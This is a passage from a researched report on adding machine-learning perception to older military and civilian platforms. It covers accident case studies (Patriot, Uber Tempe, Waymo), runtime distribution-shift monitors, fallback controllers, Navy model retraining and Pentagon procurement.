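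The older airframe contributed to the 737 MAX accidents. Its low wing left little room for larger engines, so Boeing moved them, and certification rules allowed the company to present the MAX as a new version of an approved type. But the airframe did not require engineers to rely on a single sensor, and a second was already fitted. Boeing later revised the software on the same aircraft so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

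### Patriots against friendly aircraft in 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot had newer software and a new interceptor missile. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But the units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. U.S. Army (2004) reports a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone.

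The Patriot's software classified objects by rules about how they flew, so no learned model failed here either. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no reply and fired. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared to the aircrew to be working.

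Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, listed the "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. According to ministry text quoted in an aviation forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have used the narrower range of threats known to exist in Iraq. A Tornado descending to land fit the broad criteria.

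Broad criteria make sense when most approaching objects are missiles and a miss could destroy the battery. In Iraq friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, against nine ballistic missiles engaged, a ratio of over 4,000 to one. Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,500. As a share of engagements, however, it is

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent

which matches the share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports and calls unacceptable. This is the label shift that the ship classifier met in the strait. Here it cost lives, and it would have done so with a new launcher and radar running the same rules.

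Human supervision did not prevent the errors. The Defense Science Board describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack. According to FlightGlobal, the newly trained crew that shot down the Tornado had less than a minute to decide while watching up to 50 tracks. Like the software, the crews had prepared for a different mix of objects from the one they faced. An Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills operators needed to follow other air traffic had faded.

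Poor data links probably made matters worse. The panel found that batteries could not reliably share and match tracks with other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended a better identification system and more control for operators. Extra control would help only if crews also had better information and time to use it.

### Uber's converted Volvo in Tempe

The Uber accident of 2018 is closer to the subject because an automated driving system, with sensors and software that recognised objects, had been added to the car. On the night of 18 March, the system was driving a Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona, when the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually complete record of what the system detected.

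The Volvo was a 2017 model, so Uber had converted a nearly new car. It had fitted a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars, eleven cameras and its own software. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. It then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
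|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

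Each time the system relabelled the object, it discarded the tracking history. It therefore treated the woman as newly detected and could not work out that she had been walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have automatically assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes infer that goal from continuous tracking.

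The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second to prevent violent stops for false alarms, and expected the human operator to take over. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer avoid the collision. The design did not allow hard braking only to lessen an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down, towards her phone, for five of the last six seconds, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

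Removing the one-second delay would have helped only slightly. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. In the 1.2 seconds available, the car could have lost

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

or about 8 miles an hour out of 43. The system had wasted the preceding four seconds by discarding the woman's track, and that mattered more.

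The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the Volvo's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to rank commands from two systems. The drone-boat collision off California raised a similar question of which system was in control.

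Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research separately tested an unmodified XC90 on a track, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the added system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

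After the crash, Uber moved its radars to other frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should have priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving. The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems was therefore an integration fault that engineers could repair on the same car. Uber also made its system keep an object's history when the object's label changed.

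It is harder to say whether distribution shift played a part. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether a person pushing a bicycle at night was an out-of-distribution input. Uber had certainly encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk before. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, but the software's designers had not used this recorded experience.

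The investigators placed most of the responsibility on people. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one five months before the crash, and it had no safety division.

### Waymo's converted cars

Waymo also converts production cars. Most of its fleet in 2025 was made up of Jaguar I-PACE electric cars fitted with Waymo's own cameras, radars, lidars and computers. Unlike Uber's test cars, they carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

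In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The last figure is the least certain, because serious crashes are rare.

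Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash counts because regulators require the company to report its crashes. Human crash rates are harder to establish because drivers do not report every minor collision. The 56.7 million miles were also too few to compare deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one over that distance.

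A fleet with a low crash rate can still have systematic faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. In December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo addressed both faults with software updates, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after an earlier update, so updating software quickly did not guarantee a quick repair. In January 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

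Waymo's record is strong evidence that learned perception added to a production car can work well. It is weaker evidence on whether the car's age matters, because Waymo's Jaguar and Uber's Volvo were both recent models with electronic controls. The developer's control of sensors, computers and data does not fully explain the difference between the two companies, because Uber also chose its own sensors, recorded their data and could change its software. Before the crash, however, Uber had no reliable backup for when its perception failed, and its organisation did not look for such gaps.

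In these cases, control over a system still seems to matter more than its age. Uber was able to correct its tracking and Waymo to update its whole fleet, whereas the crews at Dhahran had neither recordings of the fault nor a clear instruction to restart. Cooperation with the maker of the host platform mattered too, since Uber could not safely combine its system with Volvo's brakes until the two companies worked on it together. A contractor adding a model to a thirty-year-old aircraft may have neither that cooperation nor a free choice of sensors, in which case Waymo's results are little reassurance.

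### What investigations leave out

Investigators study systems that failed, so their reports cannot show how often such systems fail. The Patriot, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX became famous because of their accidents, while thousands of upgrades to old machines are never investigated because they cause no disaster. Comparing the number of well-known accidents among converted and new machines would therefore mostly measure which accidents received attention.

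The Tempe crash is a single event, so it gives only a rough estimate of the rate of fatal crashes. If each of Uber's 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile route, its cars had driven about 560,000 miles there. One death in that distance gives the usual 95 per cent range for the underlying rate as one death in about 22 million miles to one in about 100,000. Even that range is misleading, because investigators looked at this route only after someone had died on it.

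Crash counts also need a measure of exposure. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated driving between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car, most often from behind. NTSB gives no total mileage, so readers cannot turn the count into a rate or compare it with Waymo's. The count also does not show whether the Uber cars braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them.

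Crash records that include mileage can be used to calculate crash rates, but they rarely show what caused the crashes. Waymo's figures combine the effects of its sensors, learned models, choice of streets and remote staff. Waymo has begun to introduce a van built for it by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. Comparing the van's crash rate with the Jaguar's could eventually show what the host platform contributes, if Waymo uses both vehicles on similar streets and publishes the mileage for each.

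## Tests of remedies: monitoring, fallback control and retraining

Uber's test car had no reliable backup for when its perception failed. Engineers who want such a backup usually begin with a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks a model in use and can limit it, override it or switch it off. The monitor also needs a response to trigger, such as switching to a simpler controller, correcting the input or retraining the model.

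### Flagging a single unfamiliar input

One kind of OOD detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies one such detector, SafeML, to a program that reads traffic signs. For each of an image's three colour channels, SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance W from the training data, which is roughly the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other. If an image had the same red values as the training data except that each was 20 levels darker, the distance for red would be 20.

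A distance of 20 could be ordinary or extreme, so SafeML compares it with distances that arise by chance. It draws B random resamples of data and counts how many lie at least as far from the training data as the new image does:

p = (1/B) Σ 1[W(X*_b, X_train) ≥ W(X, X_train)]

Here X is the new image, X*_b is one of the resamples, and the bracket equals 1 when the comparison is true. A p of 0.01 means only one resample in a hundred was as far away. Under the paper's formula, SafeML marks an image as unreliable if p is 0.01 or less in any channel, although a sentence beside the formula describes a different rule. If each channel raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar images, the three together could raise one on up to 3 per cent.

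A simpler kind of detector raises an alarm when the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its most likely answer, falls below a threshold such as 0.8. The check needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated this number. But it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, like those in the Air Force test that General Simpson described. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues warn that developers cannot use a network's raw output scores to detect failures.

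Neither detector measures error directly. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones cause mistakes, so they recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong answers it catches. A check on colour values alone could pass a picture of an unknown vehicle if its paint and background had familiar colours.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. In an hour it raises

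0.01 × 10 × 3,600 = 360 false alarms

Researchers often compare OOD detectors at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs. The other 5 per cent are false alarms, which at ten inputs a second would come to 1,800 an hour. A detector that does well in a published comparison can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be usable in a cockpit.

Most of the alarms would also be false, as with the ship classifier in the strait. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar and the monitor with the 1 per cent false-alarm rate catches 95 per cent of those, it raises about 34 correct alarms an hour alongside the 360 false ones.

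Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the monitor acts. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours if they were independent, but successive video frames are nearly identical, so an oddly shaped cloud that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next two. Lin and Lee note that overcautious medical monitors have endangered patients by causing alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings.

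### When a system cannot stop

Many OOD detectors assume that the model can abstain, giving no answer when an input looks unfamiliar. Lin and Lee object that abstaining amounts to inaction, which is a poor outcome when no human can take over. A program that marks objects in drone video can abstain and leave the frame to an analyst. A car can sometimes pull over if its model abstains, but an aircraft in flight still has to be controlled.

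Arshadizadeh and colleagues' method gives an automated vehicle more options than continuing or stopping. They tested it on a simulated convoy in which automated vehicles follow one with a human driver. A program combines SafeML's warning with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors, then assigns one of six states. In the mildest state the vehicle drives normally, and in others it slows or brakes hard. If the program classifies the sign reader as unreliable, the vehicle switches to a reduced form of cruise control. The researchers set out to show that the method could improve safety and did not assess whether it runs fast enough for a real vehicle.

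The right response also depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that engineers can handle a sensor fault by adjusting the sensor or switching to a spare. But if the input shows a class of object the model has no label for, a clearer picture does not help, because the model cannot return a correct answer.

### Detecting gradual shift

One odd image may be chance, while a camera that someone has knocked askew alters every later image. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, look for lasting changes of this sort by testing whether a small neural network can tell new data from old. They treat each mission as one example. In their main test, a mission was one trip by an aircraft along a runway, and the method worked as follows:

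1. Put aside some past images at random, and divide the rest into older and more recent ones.
2. Train the network to pick the more recent image from a shuffled pair. The order of the images supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them.
3. After each new trip, pair one of its images with one of those put aside, and let the network pick the newer.
4. Update a running score, and raise an alert if it reaches 100.
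5. Add the new image to the recent set, train the network a little further, and repeat.

If conditions have not changed, no network can do better than a coin toss at step 3. After n trips with S correct picks, the score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

The score starts at 1. A correct pick multiplies it by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These multipliers average to 1, so without a shift the expected score never changes, which makes the score a martingale. Doob's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. Thirteen correct picks in a row are enough to reach 100.

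This 1 per cent covers the whole series of checks, whereas the monitor with 360 false alarms an hour had a 1 per cent chance of error on every image. However, the method needs evidence from many missions. Luo and colleagues use only one image from each trip, because images from the same trip are too alike to count as separate evidence, and they say the method is not meant to trigger a safety action during a trip.

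The researchers tested their method in a flight simulator. A network trained on clear mornings used an outside camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, and fading evening light eventually caused the aircraft to run off the runway. The method raised an alert after an average of 14.5 evening trips and caught the shift in all 100 trials. An earlier martingale method took 161 trips on average and missed the shift in 34 trials, while an improved version took 37 and missed it once. When the researchers tilted the camera instead, their method needed about 22 trips. In 300 runs without a shift, it raised two false alerts.

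They also tried it on a robot that floats across a granite table towards a docking target. After each attempt, they covered a little more of the target with white strips. The alert came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither of the older methods raised an alert before the failure. This was a single sequence of attempts, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how often one would come in time.

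A jet that taxis twice a day takes about a week to make 14.5 trips. A fleet of 15 jets could collect as many in one round of flights, and Luo and colleagues suggest pooling evidence across vehicles in this way. However, with their settings, the score tends to shrink unless the network picks correctly more than about 62 per cent of the time, so a slight shift may never raise an alert.

An alert also does not mean that the model is failing, since evening light would set one off even if the model coped with it. Luo and colleagues defend monitoring the inputs because performance can hold steady and then collapse, as when a bolt loosens slowly and suddenly falls out. Their argument is strongest where an alert leads to an inspection on the ground, because a needless inspection is far less serious than a needless emergency manoeuvre.

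Inspectors then have to find the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs two of these scores at once, one on the camera images and one on the system's outputs. A worn sensor makes the images grainier but should not change the usual spread of distances from the centreline. A new airport changes both, because its runway looks different and has a different width. In the simulator, the monitors flagged added image noise after about 15 trips and an unfamiliar airport after about 22, compared with 38 and 63 for the older martingale method. Both methods identified the correct cause in every trial and raised no false alerts.

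Aircraft maintainers need to distinguish a worn sensor from a new airport, because the first requires a replacement sensor and the second more training data. If noise in service caused large errors in the model's estimates, however, its outputs would change too, and maintainers might mistake a worn sensor for a new airport.

### Handing control to a simpler program

In fallback control, engineers keep a complex controller that they cannot fully verify and add a simple one that they can. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could not return it to safety.

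Taxiing is a convenient case because the simple controller only has to brake. Suppose a camera-guided aircraft moves at 10 metres a second and has turned 5 degrees away from the runway's direction. At a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts sideways by

25 × sin 5° ≈ 2.2 metres

If the brakes respond half a second late, the aircraft covers another 5 metres and drifts a further 0.4 metres. The monitor therefore has to act while the outer wheel still has more than 2.6 metres of pavement beside it. On a host with slower brakes, the monitor must act earlier, which causes more needless stops.

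The monitor also needs a position estimate that does not come from the camera, which satellite navigation could provide. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, both the evening light and the tilted camera made the aircraft leave the runway, and a monitor that relied on the same camera network would have received the same wrong distances. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often assume that the system's perception is correct. Luo and colleagues tested alerts, not a takeover by a fallback controller, so their results do not show how often a fallback would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

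The F-16 has a fallback of this kind that works in service and contains no machine learning. The US Air Force began equipping the jets with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. Here the complex controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system has saved several pilots, including a trainee in Arizona who passed out during a hard turn in 2016.

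The system is designed to limit false alarms. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still prevent a crash, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. It can wait that long because the ground does not move and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

Recognition has no equally simple fallback. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car. A laser can measure the distance to an object without a learned model, but it cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. A car that stopped for every object would avoid some collisions but be of little use. The pilot's switch in the VENOM F-16 solves the problem by making the pilot the fallback, which is not possible in an uncrewed aircraft.

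Lin and Lee describe a monitor that checks a vehicle's predicted movement against a safety rule without testing whether the data have shifted. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle and the monitor predicts a closest approach of 3 metres, which leaves 1 metre to spare. If its recent predictions have been wrong by up to 1.4 metres, the real path could break the rule, so the monitor raises an alarm. It copes with unfamiliar conditions by allowing for more error when its predictions prove inaccurate. In simulations of autonomous vehicles among fixed and moving obstacles, it caught most violations in good time. Lin and Lee say it needs more efficient computation before it can run in real time.

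### Correcting the input

Lin and Lee also prefer repairing a shifted input to having the model refuse it. In one method they describe, a program learned by trial and error to choose a series of image adjustments, such as removing noise or evening out the contrast. It was rewarded for bringing images closer to a reference set, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The classifier then receives the adjusted images and does not need retraining. The method partly restored accuracy under changes in weather and image faults, though Lin and Lee's summary gives no figures.

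This program could suit a retrofit because engineers can place it between an old camera and a model trained on images from a different camera. It can correct colour balance or reduce grain, but it cannot restore detail that the old sensor never captured. It also does not help when the correct label has changed, as with captured armoured vehicles.

Correction can also hide a problem. An adjusted image may resemble the model's training data while the vehicle in it remains unrecognisable. An OOD detector that examined only the adjusted image might not flag it. Engineers can reduce this risk by also checking the original image and by recording every correction, so that they notice when the corrections become larger.

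### Retraining underwater drones in Project AMMO

Retraining repairs the model itself, and how much it helps depends heavily on how long it takes. The best-documented military effort to shorten that time is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the models that recognise mines in sonar images from underwater drones. According to Verdict, the Navy began working with the Defense Innovation Unit in 2022 because its models were inaccurate and adapted too slowly to enemy attacks and changing surroundings. Slides by Navy captain Chen (2025) give the MK 18 underwater vehicle as the project's leading example.

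Mine recognition faces both covariate shift and new classes of object. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. His colleague Nick Ksiazek added that finding objects on sand differs from finding them among rocks or debris. An enemy can also lay a type of mine that is absent from the training images.

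AMMO is a chain of tools for getting a corrected model onto a drone. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* lists its tasks as monitoring models after deployment, getting data off the vehicle, retraining quickly and preparing each model for the hardware it will run on. Latent AI's tools compress models to fit small onboard computers. Another supplier's software checks the data for drift, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the recognition models come from separate developers, including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

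The published update times come from the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the project with the Navy, and from Domino Data Lab, which supplies the project's central platform. Domino Data Lab gave one set of times in an account of the project and shorter times in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*.

| Who reports it | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit officer, in Bloomberg | Deploying a model to drones | 6 months | Under 1 week |
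| Defense Innovation Unit, in Edwards | Updating models, autumn 2023 exercise | Not given | 97% less time |
| Domino Data Lab, first account | Deploying | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, first account | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later account | Deploying | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, later account | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |

The figures are broadly consistent, since a 97 per cent cut would reduce six months to about five and a half days. But no outside body has published a check of them, and they may not all measure the same steps. Part of the saving came from changing how the drones receive software. Bloomberg reports that the Navy now sends new models by remote link when a drone surfaces, whereas it previously had to take the drone out of the sea.

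Campbell said that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions took two fewer days and ten fewer sailors. Those gains come mostly from software doing a job that sailors used to do by eye. None of the figures measures how accurate the new models are, and the Navy would need to count missed mines to know what the faster updates contributed.

The project has since grown. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported one new award, and in April 2026 the Navy signed a contract with Domino worth up to $99.7 million while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, said in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. His example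 was an illustration from a vendor, and the Navy did not immediately comment on it.

His example also leaves out the slowest step, because however fast the tools are, someone first has to find, record and label pictures of Iranian mines. Maven's team had the same difficulty in Ukraine, where it needed new satellite images before it could retrain.

Even so, faster updates can make a large difference. Suppose an enemy introduces a new mine every 60 days and the Navy has images of it immediately. If each update takes six days, the model is out of date for a tenth of the time. If it takes six months, two more types of mine appear before the first correction arrives. But a six-day cycle risks leaving little time to stress-test each new version. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to a monitor's alert, including what to do immediately, how to judge the alert's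 importance and how to fix the cause.

### What each remedy needs from the host

Most input checks need little data beyond what the model already receives. An old platform that can send an image to a model can also send it to a distance check running beside the model, and a confidence check needs only the model's output. Other monitors read a network's internal calculations, which requires access to the model but not to the aircraft. An integrator who buys a sealed model from a supplier could not add this kind of monitor on an old or a new platform.

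The recency method is the easiest to add from outside. It uses one image per trip, and the uncompressed images in Luo and colleagues' taxiing test are about 216 kilobytes each. Updating the network took less than two seconds each time on a laptop, so a ground crew could run the whole check after landing. The host platform only has to save an image in the form that the model received, but some older recorders do not do this.

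Spare computing power matters more for remedies that must work within a fraction of a second, such as input correction and Lin and Lee's movement monitor. A new design can reserve capacity for them, and a retrofit can add a separate computer if the platform has the space, electrical power and cooling.

A fallback controller must be able to command the aircraft's flight controls. The Air Force first installed its ground-collision system on F-16s with digital flight-control computers, and earlier F-16s with analogue computers needed new hardware before they could use it. But an older aircraft may already have a well-tested autopilot that can serve as the simple controller, while the designers of a new aircraft have to write and verify one, as the makers of the YFQ-42A did.

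Retraining favours AI-native design most clearly, because it needs recorded inputs, a way to get them off the vehicle and permission to install new models often. Engineers can plan for all of this in a new platform, and AMMO suggests that they can add much of it to vehicles already in service, at least where the model only labels sonar images and does not steer the vehicle. The Navy may soon have a useful comparison, since the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* says that the REMUS 300, an underwater drone with an open architecture, will replace one version of the MK 18. If the Navy uses the same tools on both, it could measure how much faster it can install a corrected model on the newer vehicle and whether that vehicle then misses fewer mines.

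## Audits and programme records: what each design costs and allows

Before developers can retrain a model, someone has to extract data from systems that may serve another purpose. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) encountered this problem when they tested machine learning on maintenance records of the A-10C, a US Air Force attack aircraft. Their study is in the same RAND series as Steier and colleagues' work on cybersecurity data. The models, which predict part failures, run on the ground, so their host platform is the maintenance information system rather than the aircraft.

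### Spare parts for the A-10C

Air Force units deploy with a package of spare parts meant to last 30 days. The Air Force chooses the parts with a program that dates from the 1970s. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), the program forecasts part failures at each base, compares them with the stock on hand, and estimates how many aircraft the missing parts would ground. It then lists the purchases that would keep the most aircraft available within the budget.

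The forecast assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution. If a part fails m times in an average 30-day period, the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = mᵏ e^(−m) / k!

For m = 2, the chance of more than three failures is about 14 per cent, so a unit with three spares would run short about one time in seven. The formula's only input is the average failure rate, but an outdated rate produces the wrong spares package.

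Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several learned models on historical data. The existing method predicted failures of many parts poorly, while the learned model predicted them better and was much more cost-effective. However, updating the existing method with data brought it close to the learned model, so much of the gain seems to have come from using the records at all. A buyer who compared the learned model only with the outdated version would overestimate what machine learning adds.

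Getting the records was slow manual work with scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and the data then needed considerable cleaning. The databases work well for managing maintenance but were not designed for training models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI is practical here only as a proof of concept until the Air Force builds a proper data pipeline. This supports the claim that an older host platform makes a model harder to maintain, but the obstacle is the database rather than the A-10C's airframe, so a new aircraft would have the same problem if its mechanics used the same databases.

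Peacetime records may also be a poor guide to war. If combat flying doubled the failure rate in the example to m = 4, the chance of more than three failures would rise from 14 to 57 per cent. A learned model would similarly underestimate failures unless its inputs reflected the change, for instance by including flying hours.

Rare failures are even harder to predict. A part that fails once in ten years fails in about one of every 120 thirty-day periods, so a model that always predicts no failure is right more than 99 per cent of the time but misses every failure. For such parts, Zhang and colleagues suggest biasing the model towards predicting too many failures, or having it predict the time until a failure. They add that regular retraining could help a model adapt during a war.

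The researchers would let the existing program keep deciding which depot sends which part to which base, because dividing the failures among many bases leaves too few examples to learn from. Aerospace & Defense Technology adds that gathering the data by hand may be unrealistic for several types of aircraft. Even with automated extraction, the researchers expect the Air Force to extend the models one part and one platform at a time.

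### Predictive maintenance after two decades

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when sensors and data analysis indicate that it will soon need replacing. It does not require machine learning. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports that the Pentagon issued its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002 and told the services to begin in 2007. By late 2022 the services had pilot programmes on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on weapons maintenance, so cutting that by 1 per cent would save about $900 million.

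Some of the obstacles came from the rules for ordering parts rather than from prediction. A forecast that a part will fail is of little use to a unit that cannot order a replacement until the part breaks, and the services had only begun to let units order earlier.

Army and Navy officials gave GAO examples in which predictive maintenance may have prevented accidents on the AH-64 Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. But the services generally lacked measures of the results of predictive maintenance. The examples do not show how often the forecasts were right or how many of the parts that mechanics replaced were still sound.

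GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine. All four services now have a body responsible for predictive maintenance, but of the eight recommendations about measuring and reporting results, only the two addressed to the Navy were complete. The Navy now tracks figures such as maintenance hours per flight hour. The Army expects its first formal programmes in the 2027 fiscal year, about 25 years after the original policy, which shows that adding software to old equipment can be slow even when the software does not control the equipment.

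### Paying for a model and the right to change it

In June 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. It later examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including Maven and three other military projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how contract terms can limit what a buyer can do with either a retrofitted or a purpose-built platform. It does not compare the two, and it notes that its examples do not represent all government purchases.

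Data rights are the legal permissions to use, share or alter data and software. Officials on the more established projects told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting officers to work out which rights they needed, and still wanted more training. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage-assessment model's results with other agencies because they had not obtained the necessary rights.

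Organisations can also lose what they learn about distribution shift if they do not record it. FEMA officials found that their model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling in aerial images, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the supplier about these problems but did not document them, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other departments require officials to record such lessons.

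The Pentagon wanted Maven's software quickly and funded the early contracts without well-defined requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They have since added performance requirements, and they now give several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases. A force upgrading an old platform could use similar contracts to test products on recordings from that platform.

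The most detailed price in GAO's audit is for AI targeting software on the XM-30, a new US Army infantry combat vehicle. Suppliers' proposals included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, which implies a fleet of about 1,700. Over 20 years, the fee would come to $6 million per vehicle, on top of the vehicle's price. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for a cheaper licence. Suppliers could also charge per vehicle for software on old tanks, so the fee is not a reason to favour existing vehicles over new ones.

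Officials from Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said that programmes often budget for training a model but not for the computers that support it afterwards. They also said that five years of development followed by a long maintenance phase does not suit AI. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that a single contract can take two years to award.

### Autonomy software for the KC-135

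The KC-135, a refuelling tanker from the 1960s, is getting a much deeper retrofit than the work on the A-10C's maintenance records. Merlin, a company in Boston, is developing software to reduce the pilots' workload, then reduce the size of the crew, and eventually fly the tanker with nobody on board. Daleo reports in *Air Force Eyes Merlin Autonomy System for Entire Tanker Fleet* that a 19-month Air Force contract covers developing the software for current and future tankers, starting with the KC-135. The parties did not disclose the contract's value.

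Merlin started by collecting data from the KC-135 itself. FLYING's *Merlin Tests Autonomous Controls on KC-135* describes how engineers used flights under an Air Force waiver to learn how to design and tune the controls. Collecting this data first is a sensible precaution against distribution shift, because the developers do not have to assume that the tanker behaves like another aircraft.

The Air Force approved Merlin's airworthiness plan for the modified tanker, according to TWZ's *KC-135 Tanker With Artificial Intelligence Copilot Set To Fly Next Year*. FLYING's *U.S. Air Force Approves AI Pilot Test Plan for KC-135* reported that flights with the system were expected to begin in 2025.

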